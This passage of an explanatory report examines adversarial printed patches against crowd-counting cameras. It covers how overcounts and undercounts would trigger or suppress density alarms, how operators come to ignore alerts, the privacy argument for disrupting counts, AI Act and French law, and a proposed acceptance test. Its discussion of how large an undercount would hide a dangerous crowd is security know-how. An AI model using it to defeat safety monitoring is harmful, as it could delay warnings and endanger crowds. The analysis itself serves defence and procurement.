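where the variance measures how unevenly people are moving. Doubling the density doubles this pressure, while doubling the spread of speeds quadruples it. At Mina, the crush began about ten minutes after the pressure passed a critical value and more than 30 minutes after the outflow had dropped below its own. A system that tracked movement might have given a useful warning there even if its headcount was somewhat wrong.

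### False alarms and missed alarms

Most alarms use a simpler rule and sound when the crowd reaches a set density. In a zone of 100 square metres with a threshold of four people per square metre, the alarm sounds at 400 people.

| People present | Error in the count | Reported count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | None | 300 | No alarm |
| 300 | 135 too many | 435 | False alarm |
| 450 | None | 450 | Correct alarm |
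| 450 | 15% too few | 382 | Missed alarm |

The overcount is more realistic than the undercount. The figure of 135 is the average error in Liu and colleagues' photographs of printed patches, although the patch may not have caused all of it. The published physical tests did not include a patch designed to lower a count, and such patches had little effect even on image files. In the earlier ten-by-ten grid, an undercount patch could remove at most 9% of the people from the count. With 450 present, the software would still report about 410 and the alarm would sound. A patch could remove a larger share of the count for a zone that fills only part of the picture.

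The more dangerous the crowd, the larger the error needed to hide it, too. The alarm stays silent only if the software misses 11% of the people when 450 are present, 20% when there are 500 and 43% when there are 700, the density at which Fruin says a crowd becomes almost fluid. A steady undercount of 15% would therefore delay the alarm but not prevent it, because the reported count would reach 400 once 471 people were in the zone. If the crowd grows at a constant rate, that delay takes up nearly a quarter of the time in which the crowd goes from four people per square metre to seven.

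A missed alarm is usually much worse than a false one. If failing to act on a dangerous crowd is 100 times as bad as closing a gate needlessly, it makes sense to close the gate whenever the chance of danger is above about 1%, and most of those closures will be unnecessary.

False alarms can still do harm by sending staff to the wrong place, closing a station or pushing a crowd into a street less able to hold it. Closing a gate can itself be dangerous, because people at the back of a crowd often do not know what is happening at the front and keep pressing forward. Fruin recounts that 24 football fans died in Athens in 1981 when those in front found the exit gates locked. He also describes police at a rock concert who responded to an unruly group by herding spectators into areas with no way out.

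Warning the public is also risky, since people may rush for the exits, as investigators suspect happened in Kolkata. According to Outlook India, India's disaster management authority recommends directing people towards usable routes without sending everyone to the same exit or driving one group into an incoming crowd.

### How far operators rely on the number

Psychologists who study automation describe two opposite failures, in which people either accept a machine's output without checking it or stop responding after too many false alarms. An undercount is harmful when operators don't check it and take the absence of an alert to mean that all is well. A long series of overcounts can lead operators to stop responding to alerts.

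Even without an attack, alerts can be wrong so often that operators ignore them. *Validated Adaptation for Aerial Crowd Monitoring at Mass Gathering Scale* (2026) tested a congestion indicator for drone video on six scenes, two of which contained danger. In one, it flagged every dangerous frame, but only 23% of the frames it flagged were dangerous. Its warning came on average only 4.4 seconds before the danger, which is barely enough time for an operator to look at the right screen. In the other, it gave no warning. Two dangerous scenes are too few to establish an error rate.

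At the Cannes film festival, none of the thousands of alarms that staff processed required anyone to go to the scene. People with that experience may well be slower to act on the next alarm.

Operators can also respond to false alarms by changing the threshold. Suppose a poster adds 135 people to every reading from the example zone. If staff raise the threshold from 400 to 535, the alarm again sounds at 400 real people while the poster is there. Once the poster is gone, the alarm sounds only at 535 people, or 5.35 per square metre. An overcount could therefore lead to a missed warning later, even though the attacker never hid anyone. Removing the cause of the overcount would be safer than raising the threshold.

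An operator watching live video can spot a gross overcount but is less likely to catch an undercount. Helbing and colleagues consider live video poorly suited to recognising critical conditions, because local density can be far above the average. They found stop-and-go waves much easier to see when they played the Mina recordings at ten times normal speed, which an operator watching a live feed would not normally do.

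### Could a manipulated count cause a crush?

Wu and colleagues write that APAM's attacker wants to degrade crowd counters, "thus leading to public safety accidents (e.g., stampede accidents)". They also mention viral infections and traffic accidents. Their experiments measured counting errors. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues tested how an operator would respond to a false count, so the stampede is part of the attacker's assumed motive, not an experimental result.

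For a manipulated count to contribute to a crush, several other things have to be true:

- The crowd is already dangerously dense or could quickly become so.
- The operator relies on the number, or an automatic system acts on it.
- No steward, live picture or second sensor corrects it in time.
- The resulting action, or the failure to act, makes the danger worse.

At a well-staffed event, these conditions are unlikely to all hold at once. Seoul assigned 1,620 people to Itaewon for Halloween 2026, and many of them could have noticed a packed alley whatever the cameras reported. But nearby staff are not enough if they cannot pass on what they know. In 1991, nine people died in a crush at the bottom of a gymnasium stair at the City University of New York. Police outside had no communication with the security staff inside and did not know what was happening, although the stair was visible from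 the street.

The conditions are also linked. An event with too few stewards may also have narrow gates, no second sensor and nobody clearly in charge, so there could be very little to stop one false count from causing harm. In *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures* (2012), Helbing and Mukerji analysed the crush at the 2010 Love Parade, a music festival in Duisburg, Germany, and found that failures of planning and coordination had combined with the physical dynamics of the crowd. Turbulent movement was visible from about 16:34, and by 16:53 it affected almost the whole width of the ramp where people were trapped. An accurate alarm at 16:34 would have helped only if somebody could still have stopped people arriving and opened a way out.

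The 1989 disaster at Hillsborough, a football stadium in Sheffield, England, shows how a false count might matter. Police opened gates to relieve the pressure outside, and fans surged into enclosed terraces, where the overcrowding became fatal. No counting software was involved, but software that undercounted the people inside could lead officials today to make the same mistake. An overcount could lead them to keep a gate shut while the crowd outside became dangerous.

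Wu and colleagues' claim is therefore plausible for a badly run event, but their evidence does not show that an attack is likely to cause a crush. An attack would do so most directly by preventing a warning, which requires an undercount, and printed patches have not been shown to cause undercounts. They can cause overcounts, but an overcount leads to a crush only if the response to it is dangerous or if repeated false alarms have taught staff to ignore the system.

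### Turnout figures and police deployment

The size of a demonstration matters politically, and organisers and police often publish very different figures. Sometimes both are defensible. If a square holds 10,000 people throughout a six-hour protest and each person stays for two hours, about 30,000 attend, although no more than 10,000 are present at once.

A patch that adds 135 people to the count from one picture raises a turnout figure of 30,000 by less than half a per cent. The effect is much larger if the whole estimate is extrapolated from that picture. Suppose an analyst counts 600 people in a picture of one fiftieth of the march and multiplies by 50 to get 30,000. With the patch in view, the count is 735 and the estimate rises to 36,750. Using several pictures from different parts of the route would reduce the error. Other people can recount published photographs, so a false turnout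 figure is easier to correct than a missed safety alarm. However, the first number may already have influenced news coverage.

If police send officers whenever a gathering appears to exceed a certain size, an overcount could bring a large force to a small, peaceful protest and leave fewer officers elsewhere. A false count has a more limited effect where police decide in advance how many officers to send. O. P. Singh, a former head of police in the Indian state of Haryana, told Hindustan Times that the usual plan for a large gathering is "a list of men, points and shifts drawn up a week before". A live count could still influence where those officers go on the day or whether they close a street.

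### The argument for disrupting the count

Liu and colleagues support crowd counting for traffic planning and for preventing crushes, but oppose its use for malicious surveillance. They argue that their attack could also protect people, because disrupting such surveillance could prevent "the infringement of the right to a public meeting".

There is a serious case for this, because people at a protest usually cannot opt out of being counted, and complaining to a government that uses the count to decide which gatherings to break up may achieve nothing. An accurate count could also put protesters in physical danger if it prompts police to charge a dense crowd. In Fruin's account of Stalin's funeral procession in 1953, police and soldiers beat people with clubs while the crowd crushed others against walls and parked army vehicles.

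But PAP is poorly suited to this purpose, because its strong effect is to raise the count. A protest of 40 people counted as 175 is more likely to attract police than to escape their attention. Repeated overcounts might eventually persuade the authorities that the system is useless, but until then they could bring officers to every small meeting where someone displayed the pattern. Changing the count also would not protect anyone from face recognition.

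An attack that lowered the count would fit the privacy argument better but would be more dangerous. In Seoul, the same alert goes to the police and the fire service, so hiding a crowd from one would hide it from the other. Protesters who wanted to avoid a police deployment at two people per square metre could lose the safety warning if the density later rose to six. The person carrying the pattern would also expose everyone else in the crowd to that risk, and most of them would not know about it.

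Which danger is greater depends on the place. Protesters may lose little by disrupting the count where police routinely attack peaceful gatherings and nobody uses the cameras to keep crowds safe. But people could die if the disrupted system could otherwise have stopped trains or opened an exit before a crush. A protest can also move from one situation to the other within minutes, for instance when police block a street and the people behind keep coming.

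## What law and standards require of counting systems

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) comes closer than most laws to requiring protection against adversarial patches. Most of its duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which Article 15 requires to be accurate, robust and secure. These systems must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance", as quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The vulnerabilities listed include data poisoning, which covers backdoors like those Sun and colleagues planted. They also include model evasion, which means giving a model an input designed to make it fail. A printed patch is such an input, even if the attacker never touches the camera.

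The Act requires providers, meaning those who develop a system or sell it under their own name, to address these vulnerabilities only "where appropriate" and with measures suited to the risks. Article 15 sets no maximum error and prescribes no test, physical or digital. A provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but has considerable freedom in how to measure it. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) identify shortcomings in these provisions and offer their analysis as a basis for standards and benchmarks. They also distinguish natural changes in a model's input from adversarial ones. Article 15 makes a similar distinction, with one paragraph on errors and faults that arise in a system or its surroundings, which would include rain and umbrellas, and another on deliberate manipulation.

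### Whether a crowd counter is high-risk

Article 15 applies to a crowd counter only if the counter is high-risk. A system can be high-risk as a safety component of a product, such as a lift or medical device, that certain EU laws cover and that needs a third-party assessment. Otherwise, its intended use must appear in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses.

Annex III includes biometric systems that identify people remotely, categorise them by sensitive or protected attributes, or recognise their emotions. An anonymous crowd counter does none of these things, even if it labels somebody "person 17" until they leave the picture, because the label does not establish who they are. But the biometric rules might apply if a supplier added a function that sorted customers by ethnicity or, on a broad reading, by sex or age.

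In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Omnibus, changed the definition of a safety component to cover any component that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. The recitals add that the provider determines the intended purpose, and that systems meant solely for convenience or efficient service do not have a safety function. A supplier therefore has some reason to sell a counting system as a tool for managing queues.

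The table shows how these rules would probably apply to three anonymous crowd counters, based on a reading of the Act's text. A regulator or court might disagree.

| Possible ground for high-risk status | Shop entrance | Police control room | Station evacuation system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | No | No | No |
| Law enforcement | No | Probably not | No |
| Safety component of a listed product or sector | No | No | Probably not |
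| Dispatch of emergency services | No | Possibly | Possibly |

A counter that helps a shop manager plan staffing is not high-risk under the Act. It would probably still not be high-risk if the shop also used it to stay within a fire-safety occupancy limit, because the Act's rules on safety components apply only to certain sectors, and shops are not one of them.

The National Law Review lists law enforcement among the areas with high-risk duties, but the Act's entries under that heading cover only a person's risk of offending or becoming a victim, lie detection, the reliability of evidence, and profiling. A headcount fits none of these. It is more likely to fall under another entry in Annex III, which covers systems that dispatch emergency services or decide where they go first. A counting system that automatically sent officers to the densest street could fall under this entry, but one that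 only displayed a number beside the video probably would not. If the police bought a counting system made for shops and used it for dispatch, they might legally become its provider and take on the provider's duties.

Software used to decide when to clear a station platform has an obvious safety function, but railways are not among the sectors in Annex III, which are critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's list of product laws includes EU rail law, but in a part to which Article 15 does not directly apply. Under the Omnibus, equivalent requirements are expected to be added to those laws in due course. For now, the station counter, which has the most serious consequences, may be high-risk only if it also helps to dispatch emergency services or forms part of a listed product.

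None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Omnibus moved the start date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for products and their safety components, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A supplier that lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, the Act as first adopted set a final deadline of August 2030. This grace period could discourage improvements, since a supplier that retrained an old counter to resist adversarial patches might then have to meet all the duties.

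Connected cameras and their software must also comply with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whether or not they are high-risk. Its main duties are due to start in December 2027. A high-risk system that meets the Act's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, so far as the two overlap. The Cyber Resilience Act is mostly about more familiar weaknesses, such as poor access control, and it is unclear whether a model's reaction to a printed pattern would count as a vulnerability under it.

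### France's experimental law

France has regulated crowd-density software much more specifically. Under the statute behind the Olympic trial, *Loi no 2023-380 du 19 mai 2023* (2023), a decree names the eight events that the software may detect, including excessive crowd density. The software may be used only to prevent terrorism or serious threats to people's safety, so using it just to estimate the turnout at a demonstration would not be permitted.

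An amendment to another bill, published by the Assemblée nationale, repeats the statute's main limits. The software may not identify people biometrically, process biometric data or use facial recognition. It also may not automatically link its results to other personal data. It may only alert staff to the events it is set to detect. An alert cannot by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual, and people must remain in control of the system at all times.

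These limits protect privacy but do little for the accuracy of a count. Other parts of the statute do more for accuracy by requiring representative training data, an automatic log, and a test in conditions similar to actual use, with a validation report. An amendment on algorithmic video in shops, also from the Assemblée nationale, follows the same model. It calls for a decree issued after the data protection authority gives its opinion, training for staff who see the alerts, and a public evaluation. The statute doesn't mention adversarial patterns, but its test in realistic conditions would be a natural place to try them.

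The trial was due to end in March 2025, but Parliament extended it to 31 December 2027. In *Amendement N° CL513* (2026), K/Bidi and Faucillon opposed a further extension, without lasting success. On 14 August 2026, the Constitutional Council approved most of a new security law, known as RIPOST, and did not strike down its provisions on algorithmic video, according to La Gazette France's *Sécurité du quotidien*. The law appeared in the official journal the following Wednesday. The trial can now continue until 2030. The government's proposal, *Amendement N°907* (2026), which the Assemblée nationale adopted in July, set the end date at 31 December of that year.

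RIPOST also extends the trial beyond particular events to public places that are especially exposed to serious risks. The interior minister chooses the places. Başhoruz (2026), in *France*, reports that the transport minister named the Gare du Nord in Paris, Marseille Saint-Charles station and airports as possible sites. *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), by La Quadrature du Net, a group that campaigns against the technology, says that an authorisation can last three months and the authorities can renew it for as long as the threat persists. The group fears near-permanent use and asks whether the evaluation committee will continue. This matters for accuracy because the committee had pressed operators to check for missed events.

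### The United States, Britain and India

The main rules on public cameras in these three countries do not require operators to test crowd counters against adversarial patterns.

In the United States, much of the regulation is local. New York City's POST Act requires the police to publish how they use surveillance technology, and some other cities require police to get the council's approval before acquiring it. Illinois has a strict law on biometric data, but it covers data such as fingerprints and face geometry, not headcounts. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to test an AI system before deployment when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. The memorandum does not bind city police or stadiums, and it does not prescribe tests with adversarial patches.

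Police forces and local authorities in England and Wales must have regard to the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, under which operators should review their systems regularly and consider relevant technical standards. Private operators can adopt the code voluntarily. British data protection law applies to video in which people are identifiable, but its accuracy principle covers only personal data, and a crowd total is not personal data about anyone in the crowd. The rules for sports grounds are more directly relevant to counting. A local authority can make attendance records a condition of a ground's safety certificate, whatever method the ground uses to count spectators.

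India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 allows the state broad exemptions. Since April 2025, India has also required security tests for new surveillance cameras, including checks of access control, encryption and software. Like the French operators' encryption, these measures protect against intruders but not against printed patterns.

### What a buyer can ask for

A public buyer can require more than the law does by writing tests into the contract. Mumbai could do this for a crowd-monitoring pilot that its municipal corporation approved in 2026. The pilot would cover at least five places, and the proposed sites include the Gateway of India and the Siddhivinayak Temple. Officials will issue tenders after estimating the cost, according to Acharya in The Indian Express. Acharya's report mentions no accuracy figure or security test, but a tender could still include both.

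The councillor who proposed the pilot wants the counts for sanitation, drinking water, traffic and security, which need different levels of accuracy. A steady undercount of 20% would be a nuisance when planning toilets but could dangerously delay a safety alarm. A tender that specified only "95% accuracy" would not distinguish between these uses.

### Standards and guidance

Technical standards can give buyers a common vocabulary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on predictive models such as crowd counters. Article 15 also lists the first two. Privacy attacks try to extract information about the training data or the model and need not change a count.

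The taxonomy also classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge of the model. It does not set a pass mark, but a buyer could use it to specify the attacker a product must withstand, such as someone who can put up a poster but cannot reach the network or obtain the model's parameters.

ETSI, a European standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI systems in 2025 as TS 104 223. The requirements build on a voluntary British code of practice and include security testing. The more specialised international series ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 surveys ways to assess it, and Part 2 covers formal methods, which calculate guaranteed limits on a model's output. Wu's bounds for crowd counters are an example.

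These documents are guidance unless a law or contract makes them binding. European harmonised standards have a stronger effect. Under the AI Act, a system that meets such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. A provider may comply another way but must then show that its method is adequate.

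### A proposed acceptance test

No regulator requires the following test. It is a proposal based on the evidence in the earlier sections, and its numbers are illustrative.

The operator would first measure the installed cameras' ordinary errors, recording whether each count was too high or too low and separating the results by crowd density and weather. Two people would count each sample independently. The invented results below show why one overall average is not enough.

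| True density | Dry daylight | Night | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 people per m² | +3% | 0% | −4% |
| 2 to 4 | −2% | −6% | −12% |
| Over 4 | −9% | −15% | −28% |

The nine errors average about −8%, but the count in heavy rain is 28% too low, so an alarm set at four people per square metre would not sound until the true density reached 4 / 0.72 = 5.6.

Thirty samples for each combination would make 270 in all. If the errors within a combination had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average would be uncertain by about

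1.96 × 15 / √30 = 5.4 percentage points

in either direction. This assumes that the samples come from different occasions, since thirty frames from the same minute would contain little more information than one. Staging a dangerously dense crowd for the test would be irresponsible, so those samples would have to come from recordings of past events that the supplier had not used for training.

An independent laboratory would then test physical patches while the counter ran separately from the live alarms. For each placement, it would record the scene with the adversarial pattern, with an ordinary poster of the same size, and with neither. If a hall held 60 people and the counts were 140, 66 and 62, the pattern's design would account for about 74 phantom people and the ordinary poster for four. The supplier should give the laboratory confidential access to the model, because a patch designed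 on another model could make the product look safer than it is. At a doorway, the laboratory should test complete walks past the camera and compare the final totals.

If none of 60 independent placements caused an unacceptable error, the operator could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 5% for that kind of pattern under those conditions, but a new pattern might cause errors more often.

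During normal use, the operator would compare the camera's count with an independent one, such as gate data or regular manual counts. The log would record each count, the time, the software version, the zone's outline, every alert and the staff's response. None of this requires storing images, so the operator could keep the log for a long time. Video is more sensitive, and French law generally limits its storage to a month, so the operator would need a procedure for quickly saving the relevant frames after a disputed count.

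Staff also need to know when to disregard the number. They should do so if:

- the camera has moved or its view is blocked;
- the conditions are outside those in the test;
- the independent count differs by more than an agreed margin;
- the count rises faster than the entrances allow.

They would then rely on the live picture, the second count and colleagues on the ground. A high count alone could trigger a check, but a low count alone should never cancel a warning from another source. Under a related requirement in the AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard its output.

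Testing one camera would take 105 hours. At ten minutes per manual count, two people would need 90 hours in total for the 270 samples, and recording 60 patch placements three times for five minutes each would add 15 hours. Repeating everything for all 218 cameras that Yongsan inspected before Halloween would take almost 23,000 hours. Testing one camera from each of six groups with similar heights and views would reduce this to 630 hours, including 90 for the patch trials, but the results from one camera might not hold for every other camera in its group. These figures exclude the laboratory's design work. The operator would also have to repeat at least some of the tests after a major software update.

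An operator with a small budget should spend it on reducing ordinary errors before testing for patch attacks. No patch attack on a deployed counter has been confirmed, whereas heavy rain, badly placed cameras and missing software have already left crowds unmonitored. Recording signed errors, making an independent count and keeping a good log would improve safety even without an attack, and would make an attack easier to recognise. Patch trials can wait until the counter works acceptably without an attacker, and a shop may never need them. They are most worth paying for where the software closes gates or changes street signs without an operator's approval.
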